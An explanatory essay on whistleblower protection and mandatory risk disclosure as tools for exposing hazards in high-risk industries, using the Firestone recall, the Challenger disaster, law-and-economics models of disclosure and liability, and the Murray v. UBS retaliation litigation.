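# Whistleblower Protection and Mandatory Risk Disclosure as Oversight Tools in High-Risk Technology Industries

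## What are the two tools, and what problem do they address?

Whistleblower protection and mandatory risk disclosure are two legal tools for getting information about danger out of the organisations that create it. Whistleblower protection shields people who work in or close to a company when they report its wrongdoing or hazards to someone able to act. Mandatory risk disclosure requires the company itself to tell a regulator or the public about the risks of its activity. Governments have used both for decades in finance, aviation, nuclear power and car making, and lawmakers have recently begun to apply them to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

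### The information gap

A company learns about its product by designing it, testing it, selling it and handling complaints. Outsiders learn much less. A regulator sees mainly what the company files, a buyer sees the product and the advertising, and the people a failure would injure may not know that the product exists. Economists call this difference in knowledge information asymmetry.

*Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), describes a lethal example. In 2000 the US Senate investigated a series of crashes in which Firestone tyres came apart and the vehicles, many of them Ford Explorers, rolled over. Documents from Firestone and Ford indicated that both companies had known of a pattern of fatal accidents and done nothing to warn drivers. The public found out by chance, after a Houston television station reported in February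 2000 on lawsuits that blamed the tyres and the rollovers for thirty deaths. Firestone took another six months to acknowledge the problem and recall 6.5 million tyres, and the final death toll was 271.

Some companies have tried to keep the public from learning what they knew about the risks of their products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes how cigarette manufacturers in 1954 paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger of smoking. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not ascribe the same motives to AI companies.

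But a company can stay silent about a fault without acting in bad faith. A recall costs money this quarter, and the accident it would prevent may never happen. The person who knows of the fault may also be four levels below the person who could order the recall, in which case the information is stuck inside the company and the board knows as little as the regulator.

The gap is most harmful in industries loosely called high-risk. Accidents in these industries are rare but severe, so a regulator cannot wait for casualty figures to show which designs are unsafe. A type of reactor or airliner may run for years without a serious accident and still have a fatal flaw. The technology is also opaque to the people who depend on it; an airline passenger, for example, cannot inspect flight-control software. And few people outside the industry have both the training and the access to check its claims.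 *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) makes this point about AI, where often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks.

The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), is based on similar considerations. It applies in areas where enforcement needs strengthening, insiders report too little and a breach can seriously harm the public. These areas include financial services, product safety, transport safety and nuclear safety.

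### Whistleblower protection

Legal definitions of a whistleblower differ on what the report must be about. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* (2014), which does not bind its member states, covers anyone who reports or discloses, in the context of their work, information on "a threat or harm to the public interest". The EU directive requires the report to concern a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. This difference matters for new technology, where a dangerous practice may break no rule. The directive covers many people besides employees, including contractors' staff, shareholders, trainees, former workers and job applicants.

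Protection can have up to three parts, and a legislature may enact one without the others.

Whistleblower protection centers on a ban on retaliation, which means harming someone for reporting. The EU directive defines retaliation as any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment. Its list of examples includes dismissal and demotion, as well as bad references, withheld training, industry-wide blacklisting, damage to a person's reputation on social media and referral to a psychiatrist. A report that entitles the person who made it to this protection is called a protected disclosure. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, its recipient and how it is made (the exact legal tests come later).

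A reporting channel is the route by which a report reaches its receiver, the agency, board or public that must act on it. Without one, an employee protected from retaliation would still not know whom to tell. EU law distinguishes internal reporting, within the organisation, from external reporting to a public authority and from public disclosure, for example through the press. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days, and must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The law protects public disclosure under narrower conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public or an earlier report that led to no appropriate action.

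An award is money paid to a whistleblower, usually a share of the penalty that results from the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offers such awards. According to *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, a notice on the SEC's website, the commission may pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected when high-quality original information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The EU directive provides no award, though it lets member states give whistleblowers financial assistance during legal proceedings. It does not cover registered informants who report for payment. An SEC-type award also depends on a large fine, so it offers nothing to an engineer who reports a hazard early enough that no fine results.

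Whistleblower protections differ in how much they require of companies. Bullock and Arnold defend a US bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, partly because it imposes no affirmative obligations, so a company can comply by not punishing whistleblowers. That is true of a bare ban on retaliation but less true of the EU model, which requires companies to staff a reporting channel, follow up on reports and keep records.

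### Mandatory risk disclosure

Mandatory disclosure puts the duty on the company, whether or not any employee is worried. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe it as a tool governments use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. According to *Governance by Transparency*, markets do not produce all the information people need to choose well, and only a government can compel its release and make the arrangement permanent.

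Such duties come in four forms.

| Form | Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan or risk assessment | The company | A regulator, sometimes also the public | Before the activity starts, and often again when it changes |
| Published hazard data | The company, or an agency that tests its products | Buyers, neighbours, investors | At fixed intervals or at the point of sale, whether or not anything has gone wrong |
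| Incident report | The company; in some systems also doctors or users | A regulator or accident investigator | After a defined harmful or dangerous event, usually within a deadline |
| Near-miss report | Often the individual worker, sometimes the company | Often a body with no power to punish | After an event that could have caused harm but did not |

A safety plan sets out what could go wrong and what the company will do about it, while a risk assessment estimates how likely and how bad each failure would be. Both are forms of ex ante reporting, or disclosure before harm occurs. Pesticide manufacturers, for example, supply toxicity studies. Bommasani and colleagues write that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses such studies to judge human exposure and long-term ecological effects. Specialists read these documents and can ask for more information.

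Lay people read published hazard data, which affects how it is presented. *Governance by Transparency* defines this type of disclosure by five features: the law requires it to be public, companies or other organisations provide it, the information is standardised and comparable, it concerns specific products or practices, and it serves a defined public purpose. After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress in 1986 required manufacturers to publish their toxic releases for each factory and chemical. After deaths linked to Firestone tyres, it ordered rollover ratings for new cars. Government tests simplify the probability that a car will roll over in a single-vehicle crash to a star rating, where five stars mean a chance of 10 percent or less and one star means 40 percent or more.

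An incident report is a compulsory notice that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Bommasani and colleagues list four things that the designer of a reporting system must decide: which events count, what the report must contain, who must or may file it, and who can see it. In the United States, aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board and vehicle safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The first decision sets the reporting threshold, the legal definition of how serious an event must be before anyone has to report it. A low threshold may overwhelm the recipient with trivial reports, but with a high one the recipient will miss the small failures that come before a large one.

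Near-miss reports reveal some of those small failures, but the word "mandatory" describes them less well than it describes other disclosures. Many reporting schemes are voluntary because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the person who caused it. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots do not report directly to the agency that polices them. EU aviation law also protects workers who report their own honest mistakes, under a principle known as "just culture". The two tools overlap here because the report is part of a disclosure system and the reporter needs a whistleblower's protection.

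### Licensing, audits and civil liability

Licensing, audits and civil liability also address these hazards. Licensing requires a company to get an authority's approval before it starts an activity, whereas a company under a pure disclosure duty may go ahead once it has reported. An audit brings in an independent examiner, who can find hazards that the company has missed, while whistleblowing and disclosure can only pass on what somebody inside already knows. Civil liability lets injured people sue for compensation, a process that Bommasani and colleagues call "inherently reactive and piecemeal", though litigation eventually forced the tobacco industry to release its internal evidence.

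In practice the instruments overlap. Regulators use the pesticide studies to decide whether the product may be sold, and an auditor can check a plant against its published safety plan.

### A faulty valve, from discovery to accident

An invented case makes it easier to see where each tool could bring a hazard to light. (Whether disclosure belongs before the harm and whistleblowing after it, as people often claim, is the question of the next section.)

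A company stores solvent under pressure in forty tanks, each with a relief valve that should open when the pressure gets too high. Before the plant starts up, the company files a safety plan with the regulator, listing excess pressure as a hazard and the valve as the safeguard. The company writes the plan honestly, but the plan is wrong because solvent vapour slowly corrodes the valve's spring, which nobody yet knows. A careful official might ask how the valve behaves after a year in the vapour, but the company can't answer if it has never run that test.

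Eighteen months later, an engineer removes six valves for maintenance, tests them on a bench, and finds that two stick shut. Whistleblower protection can now begin to matter, because one person knows about the fault and has it in her notes. She makes an internal report to her manager, who postpones the replacement until the next planned shutdown, eleven months away. Many disclosure duties are fairly loose, but if the law requires the company to revise its safety plan when it learns of a new way for the equipment to fail, the company must now do so. A correct revision would inform the regulator of the fault without the engineer having to risk reporting it there herself.

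She can also go to the regulator herself. EU rules let her do this without telling her manager first, and before any accident, as long as she is reporting a breach that has occurred or is very likely to. So if no rule covers corroded springs, a law modelled on the EU rules may not protect her, whereas one that followed the Council of Europe definition would require only a threat to the public interest.

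Four months later, a valve sticks in service. The pressure climbs, and a control-room operator notices and vents the tank by hand. If there is a confidential scheme for reporting near misses like this one, he can report that the valve failed to open. He will not mention corrosion, because he does not know about it. Whoever receives the report would have to compare it with similar reports from other plants that use the same valve.

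In the autumn another valve sticks and a seam gives way, releasing 300 kilograms of solvent. Nobody is hurt. If the reporting threshold for a spill is 500 kilograms, the company does not have to file an incident report. The neighbours can see the release in the plant's annual figures the following spring, but those figures list only the quantity of the chemical, not the valve failure.

In the tenth month after the bench test, a tank bursts and kills two workers. The company must now file an incident report, and investigators will find the corroded spring within days. But the company may leave the bench test and the postponed replacement out of its account. If it does, the engineer, or a colleague who saw her notes, is again the most likely source of that information. EU law covers her at this stage too, because whistleblowers may report attempts to conceal a breach.

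## Does one tool act after harm and the other before it?

The wording of the law gives good support to the common claim that whistleblowing works after harm and mandatory disclosure before it, but the claim is incomplete. A typical whistleblower statute protects reports of a violation that has happened or is on the way. An employee can sue under a ban on retaliation only after the employer has retaliated. Awards come later still, after the authority has collected a penalty. By contrast, a company that must file a safety plan has to do so before the plant opens, even if every valve works and no employee has a complaint. If the two tools differed only in this way, a government worried about rare and severe accidents should put nearly all its effort into disclosure.

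The idea that one tool acts after harm and the other before it fails to distinguish three dates that can be years apart: when a legal right or duty arises, when somebody passes on the information, and when the company changes what it does. The engineer who found the corroded valves could have reported them ten months before the fatal burst, but she would have had a retaliation claim only if the company had later punished her for it.

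The claim also depends on equating a violation with harm. A plant that skips a required inspection breaks the law that day, but an accident may follow years later or never. Where the law imposes many duties in advance, a whistleblower can report a breach long before anyone gets hurt.

### The Challenger warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. A seal had failed in one of the solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the booster's joints.

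Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had described this failure six months earlier. Letters of Note's *The Result Would Be a Catastrophe* (2009) reproduces the memo he sent to the company's vice president for engineering on 31 July 1985. On a recent flight, the main ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup ring. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between booster segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to work on the problem, because the unofficial one formed twelve days before was "essentially nonexistent".

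The engineers objected again on the eve of the launch. Witnesses gave the details to the 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight considerable soot blew past the main seals. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to press into a gap. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. A senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. During that time, one of its executives told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then returned to the call and recommended launching.

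So the insiders spoke before the harm, and more than once. Whether a whistleblower law would have covered them is less clear. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, testified that the cold violated no launch criterion and required no waiver. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued the opposite that night: he understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and thought that flying outside such a limit did violate the criteria. Under a law that protects only reports of an actual violation, an engineer who went over his managers' heads would have had to win this technical argument to find out whether he had any protection. (Some laws ask only for a reasonable belief.)

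According to Letters of Note, colleagues shunned Boisjoly after he gave his memo to the commission, and he had to leave the company. Any retaliation claim based on this treatment would have arisen only after the crew had died.

NASA's disclosure procedure also took place before the launch. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready to fly, and successive levels of management reviewed the certificates. Thiokol signed its certificate for the boosters on 9 January, nineteen days before the accident, without mentioning the O-ring problems, and the commission found no mention of them in several inches of review papers. Yet since December 1982 NASA had classed the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985 it had placed a formal constraint on further launches because of them, and Mulloy had waived that constraint for six flights in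 a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The comparison is loose because this procedure linked a contractor to its customer, and a company's legal duty to an independent regulator might have worked better. But the certificate shows that a document can be submitted well before the harm and still omit the hazard. Bad communication was only part of the trouble. Mulloy and his colleagues discussed the engineers' evidence for about two hours and disagreed with it. The commission's history of the joint also records that Thiokol did not accept the implications of early tests, and that managers at both organisations came to treat the fault as an acceptable flight risk.

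### Fear of exposure, and reports that follow an event

Managers may also change their behaviour because a whistleblower might come forward later. This reasoning comes from the economics of penalties. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) considers a company that pays for a harm of size *h* only with probability *q*. The damages must then be *h*/*q* for the expected payment to equal the harm.

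Suppose a company's waste will do $10 million of damage unless the company spends $4 million on treatment. If outsiders have only a one-in-five chance of tracing the damage to the company, it expects to pay $2 million and has a financial reason to skip the treatment. Now suppose employees have a safe way to report the dumping, which raises the chance to one in two. The expected payment rises to $5 million, so the company has a financial reason to treat the waste before anyone has reported anything or any damage has occurred. Studies of financial fraud have tried to measure the size of this effect.

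Disclosure duties often begin only after something has happened. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) quotes a US Food and Drug Administration rule for trials of new drugs. The rule required a written report of any adverse experience with the drug that was "both serious and unexpected", by which point a patient had already been harmed. It also required a report of any finding in laboratory animals that suggested a significant risk to people, which might come before the first human injury. California's AI law, SB 53, also combines advance disclosure with incident reports.

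A report made after one injury can still prevent others. When doctors running a drug trial are notified that a first patient has reacted badly, they can stop giving the drug to the rest. An investigator who reads about one burst tank can have the valves changed at thirty other plants.

### Penalties after the accident and rules before it

The before-and-after claim resembles an older argument in economics about whether to control dangerous activities by civil liability, after the harm, or by safety regulation, which prescribes precautions in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide which is preferable:

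- Who knows more about the risk. If the company understands its plant better than any official does, it can choose better precautions, and liability leaves the choice to the company.
- Whether the company could pay for all the harm. If it could not, the threat of having to pay loses force.
- Whether anyone would sue. A victim may not know who caused an illness, and a company that expects to escape a lawsuit has less reason to take care.
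- Administrative cost. Courts do their work only when harm occurs, while inspectors generally have to visit safe plants as well as dangerous ones.

In the 1983 working-paper version, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways, though he did not think liability should disappear. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) reasons that regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, while companies under liability take too little care because they may escape suit or be unable to pay. Because the two instruments have different weaknesses, using both is generally better than using either alone.

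The four factors concern a different pair of tools, but they help show what whistleblower protection and disclosure can each add. Disclosure gives the regulator more information, which improves rules set in advance. A whistleblower can do that too, and can also make it harder for a company to escape liability for harm it has already caused. Neither tool solves the problem of a company that doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it causes.

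That last point matters a great deal where accidents are rare and enormous. An injurer whose assets fall short of the harm has too little incentive to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, and a precaution that removes the danger costs $3 million, so society would gain from it. But the company can lose at most its $100 million, so its own expected loss is $1 million, and it saves money by going without the precaution. Raising the fine to $5 billion would not change this, and neither would a better chance of being caught, since the calculation already assumes that the company gets caught every time.

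Shavell's 2008 entry lists several remedies, including minimum asset requirements, criminal liability and safety regulation. Regulation helps in this example because it can attach a smaller penalty to an earlier act. If a regulator orders the precaution and fines the company $6 million for omitting it, the company can afford the fine, but it would rather spend the $3 million if it expects to be caught more than half the time. An official who visits once every few years may not catch violations that often. An employee who sees that the equipment was never installed might make detection likely enough, and can report it before any accident happens. In such an industry, early reports by insiders are worth much more than evidence for a lawsuit whose damages the company could never pay.

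### Why a company might disclose unprompted

Companies might reveal their risks even without a duty to do so. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic argument for this in 1981. Suppose five companies make heaters, and their expected harm per heater (the cost of injuries averaged over all the heaters a company sells) is $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the range but cannot tell the heaters apart.

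If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, $30, and will pay that much less for any heater. The makers of the $10 and $20 heaters are therefore better off publishing their figures. The average among the silent companies is then $40, so the $30 maker publishes too. That raises the average to $45, and the $40 maker publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can infer that its figure is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, there would be little need for mandatory disclosure.

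Voluntary disclosure fails if some companies do not know their own figure. Polinsky and Shavell point out that buyers then cannot treat silence as an admission of a bad result, because some silent companies never ran a test. Disclosure can also fail when every company knows its quality and disclosing it is free. The economist V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author show that more information can make buyers more sensitive to price, so a company with a good product may stay silent to avoid a price war.

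Unravelling is also harder to rely on in high-risk industries, because it depends on buyers who expect to bear the harm themselves. The neighbours of a solvent plant don't buy the solvent, and the risk of a tank bursting near someone else's house gives customers little reason to pay less for it.

### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A law that requires companies to publish what they know may also discourage them from finding out more. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe a paradox in which a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller may as well run the test and publish the result. When disclosure is mandatory, anyone with a result must publish it, so buyers take silence to mean that the seller has no result,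 and a seller who chose not to test can truthfully plead ignorance.

Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing was free. Polinsky and Shavell assume it has a cost and ask whether society could be better off without the duty to disclose. In one of their examples, a product costs nothing to make. One potential buyer in ten values it at 7 and the rest value it at 5. The harm to a user has a 25 percent chance of being 4 and a 75 percent chance of being 6, which averages 5.5. Users get no compensation. A test reveals whether the harm is 4 or 6, and it costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the other half.

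Under mandatory disclosure, only buyers who value the product at 7 will buy it untested. They will pay 1.5 and make up a tenth of the market, so the company earns 0.15 per potential buyer. If a test shows a harm of 4, the company can sell to everybody at a price of 1. If the test shows a harm of 6, the company has to publish the result and can sell only to the buyers who value the product at 7, also at a price of 1, so it earns 0.1 per potential buyer.

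Under voluntary disclosure, the company can keep quiet about a test result of 6. Buyers know that some silent companies have bad results, so they raise their estimate of the harm from 5.5 to 5.71. The price of a silent company's product falls to 1.29, whether or not the company ran a test.

| Profit per potential buyer (rounded) | Disclosure mandatory | Disclosure voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.150 | 0.129 |
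| Test shows a harm of 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test shows a harm of 6 | 0.100, after publishing | 0.129, by staying silent |
| Average with a test, before its cost | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Gain from testing | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Choice when the test costs 0.2 | Does not test | Tests |

Testing is worth more to a company under voluntary disclosure because a bad result does less damage and going without a test leaves the company under suspicion. Companies whose test costs 1 never run it.

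In this example the voluntary rule also produces slightly higher social welfare, 0.163 against 0.15, after subtracting the cost of the tests. All of that gain comes from good news, which attracts buyers who would not otherwise have bought. Companies never disclose the bad news. A buyer who values the product at 7 pays 1.29 to a silent company, and if she suffers a harm of 6, she ends up 0.29 worse off than if she had bought nothing. If the product is usually the safer kind, with an 80 percent chance that the harm is 4, Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure produces higher welfare, 0.79 against 0.70, because the same companies test under both rules. They could not find a simple condition that determines which rule produces higher welfare.

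The objection is therefore real, but it is weaker for high-risk industries than it first looks. Regulators of dangerous technology mostly want the unfavourable results, which companies keep to themselves when disclosure is voluntary. Companies can also test too much. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. However, the 2010 example leaves out repairs. A company that privately learns of a fault may fix it, so the test can be worth running even if nobody outside sees the result. The possibility that an employee will reveal the result also alters the company's choice between reporting and concealing it.

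Liability also changes a company's incentive to test for hazards. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a company must compensate every victim however careful it was, buyers no longer care about the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. The company still wants to know the risk, because it will pay for the harm. A company that could not pay for the worst accident has less reason to find out, so this judgment-proof problem weakens the case for relying on liability to get hazards tested.

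### Adding a duty to test

A government could make testing compulsory as well as disclosure, but officials would have to know which tests to order. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure, since companies could no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant. The American rules they describe made bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and did not make them test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to measure whether the smoke was toxic.

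The solvent company could have passed a required test of new valves every year without learning what the vapour did to old ones. The people who know which test is missing are often the ones working with the equipment. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not. He told them that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back.

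A duty to test also determines who has the burden of proof. Thiokol's vice president for engineering told the Challenger commission that the company had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. On the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. If a rule had required a successful test at the expected temperature before any launch, the missing data would have counted against launching.

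Someone must still find out whether a company has run its tests and published all the results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find this out at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. But officials have to know whom to question, and an insider who comes forward can tell them.

The timing of each tool, date by date, looks like this:

| Tool | When the right or duty arises | When the information can arrive | When behaviour can change |
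|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Protection starts with a qualifying report; a claim arises once the employer retaliates | As soon as an insider knows of the hazard and is willing to speak | Before harm, if the receiver acts or managers fear exposure |
| Award | After an authority has collected a penalty | Before or after harm, once there is a punishable violation | Before harm, through fear of exposure, if the company could pay the penalty |
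| Safety plan or risk assessment | Before the activity starts, and at any required update | Before harm, if the company has found the hazard and includes it | Before harm, if the company or the regulator acts on it |
| Compulsory test with disclosure | Usually before sale or start-up | Before harm, for the hazards that the test covers | Before harm, if a bad result stops or changes the product |
| Published hazard data | At fixed intervals or at the point of sale | Before or after harm | When buyers or neighbours respond, or when the company expects them to |
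| Incident report | After a defined event | After that event and before the next one | In time for the next event; sometimes earlier, if the company wants to avoid having to report |
| Near-miss report | After an event that could have caused harm | Before the harm | Before harm, if the receiver recognises the pattern |

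## How does the law protect a whistleblower, and does the protection hold?

A ban on retaliation gives a fired employee a legal claim, though an employer can still fire her. The worth of that claim depends on what she reported, whom she told, what she can prove about the employer's reasons and how long she can wait. American federal law contains more than twenty such bans, many of them written for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. Congress passed one of them, Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. It is a useful ban to examine in detail because a single claim under it reached the Supreme Court and lasted more than thirteen years.

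### A claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, wrote reports for clients on securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that the reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk for those securities pressed him to support their business strategies in his reports. Murray reported the pressure to his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him from his position. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint.

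The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, investigates these claims. The requirements below come from the statute's text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

| Element | What section 806 requires | Murray's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A publicly traded company, certain subsidiaries, a credit-rating agency, or a contractor or agent of one of these | UBS |
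| Subject | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or of a federal law on shareholder fraud | Pressure on research that had to be independent |
| Belief | The employee reasonably believes that the conduct is a violation | He believed the traders were breaking SEC rules |
| Recipient | A federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | His supervisor |
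| Adverse action | Dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment or other discrimination in the terms of employment | Dismissal |
| Causal link | The report was a "contributing factor" in the adverse action | Disputed |
| Employer's defence | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report | UBS pointed to mass job cuts |
| Deadline | 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it | He began legal action about six months after his dismissal |
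| Remedies | Reinstatement with seniority, back pay with interest, and special damages, including legal costs | A jury awarded him $903,300 |

The reasonable belief standard can protect an employee even if she is mistaken. Courts generally ask whether she honestly believed there was a violation and whether someone with her training could reasonably have thought so. She does not have to prove that a violation occurred, as a Challenger engineer might have had to under a law that covered only actual violations.

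The list of recipients does not include journalists, so an employee who goes straight to a newspaper has no claim under this section for that disclosure. The statute does let her take her case to a federal court and ask for a jury if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Her employer cannot make her waive that right in advance or force the dispute into private arbitration.

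The remedies aim to restore what the employee lost, which limits how well they deter retaliation. Shavell's reasoning about damages applies here too. If employers have to pay only for those losses, and many employees never sue or never win, retaliation costs employers much less on average than it costs the employees they fire.

### What counts as a contributing factor

Most of the dispute over Murray's claim was about why he lost his job. Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining, and UBS gave another reason. The bank said it let Murray go as part of thousands of job cuts after a $2.3 billion loss at a London trading desk, according to *UBS règle un litige de longue date avec un dénonciateur*, by the Reuters journalists Stempel and Luthi.

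Congress made the burdens of proof uneven in order to deal with this problem. Murray had to show that his complaint more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. UBS then had to prove, to the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired an otherwise identical employee who had not complained. Suppose the jurors thought there was a 60 percent chance that the job cuts would have reached Murray anyway. UBS would win on that point under the ordinary civil standard, but it would lose under this one. (Courts do not attach exact percentages to these standards.)

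The jury found for Murray. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in February 2024. It held that treating an employee worse because of his report is enough, whether or not the employer feels hostility towards him. So if a manager responds to an analyst's complaint by moving him to a duller job, the analyst can have a claim even if the manager meant to spare him more quarrels with the traders.

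A year later the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, this time because of how the trial judge had defined a contributing factor. The judge had told the jury that it is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges held that a report must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report then affects how the dismissal comes about, even if it plays no part in the decision.

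The jury had raised something close to this fine distinction during deliberations. Jurors asked whether UBS's decision included people who contributed only inactively, and gave the example "I'm not fighting for him." A manager who stops defending an employee when cuts come leaves very little evidence. The 2025 ruling does not rule out a claim based on that kind of silence, but the employee would have to prove that it helped cause his dismissal.

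The ruling may matter well beyond banking. Sarbanes-Oxley takes its burdens of proof from the federal aviation whistleblower law, and about a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use the same standard, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). Murray told the Supreme Court in his second petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), that eight other appeals courts had adopted the definition that the Second Circuit rejected. The Second Circuit answered that none of the cases he cited had decided what a judge should tell a jury, and that only three concerned Sarbanes-Oxley. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). For now, an employee's chances may depend partly on where she sues.

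Murray lost the $903,300 verdict and the award for his legal bills, which Insurance Journal (2025) reports as $1.77 million. By March 2026, he and UBS had reached a settlement in principle through mediation. Someone who wins reinstatement after that long may find that the old job no longer exists. Because the legal bills were nearly twice the verdict, an employee could hardly have continued without a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

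### Who qualifies, and for reports about what

A retaliation claim can fail before a court considers why the employer acted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave securities whistleblowers another claim, with double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

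Murray had told only his supervisor, so a Dodd-Frank claim by him would have failed too. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover internal reports, but with weaker remedies and a shorter filing deadline. An employee who knows this has a reason to report to the SEC before she tells her manager, or at the same time, even if the manager could fix the problem sooner.

When the danger comes from a technology, the subject of the whistleblower's report is an even greater obstacle. The engineer who found the corroded valve springs has evidence of a hazard but not of fraud. She would probably have no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley unless she reasonably believed the company was also deceiving its investors, for example by telling them it had tested all its safety valves.

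The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civilian employees of the US government. Besides violations of law, it protects reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who reports such a danger doesn't need to identify a broken rule. But the danger must be substantial and specific, so general unease, such as a feeling that a plant was careless with solvent, would not qualify. A report of bench tests in which two of six pressure valves stuck shut probably would.

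The same act also makes causation easier to prove. The Second Circuit noted that a government employee can establish a contributing factor by showing that the official who acted against her knew of the report and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. A gap of about a month, like the one in Murray's case, would have helped him considerably under that test. But the valve engineer works for a private company, so this act does not cover her either.

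A whistleblower may have a claim under section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects private-sector workers who complain about health and safety at work. However, she must file it within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. Someone who reports a suspected fraud on shareholders has 180 days.

### The European rules

The EU directive of 2019 makes it easier for a whistleblower to establish causation than Sarbanes-Oxley does. A claimant must show that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. Under such a rule, Murray's complaint and dismissal would have been enough to shift the burden of proof to UBS, and the parties would not have needed to litigate the meaning of "contributing" for years. But the directive does not require the employer's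 proof to be clear and convincing, so an employer with a plausible reason may find it easier to defend itself in some national courts.

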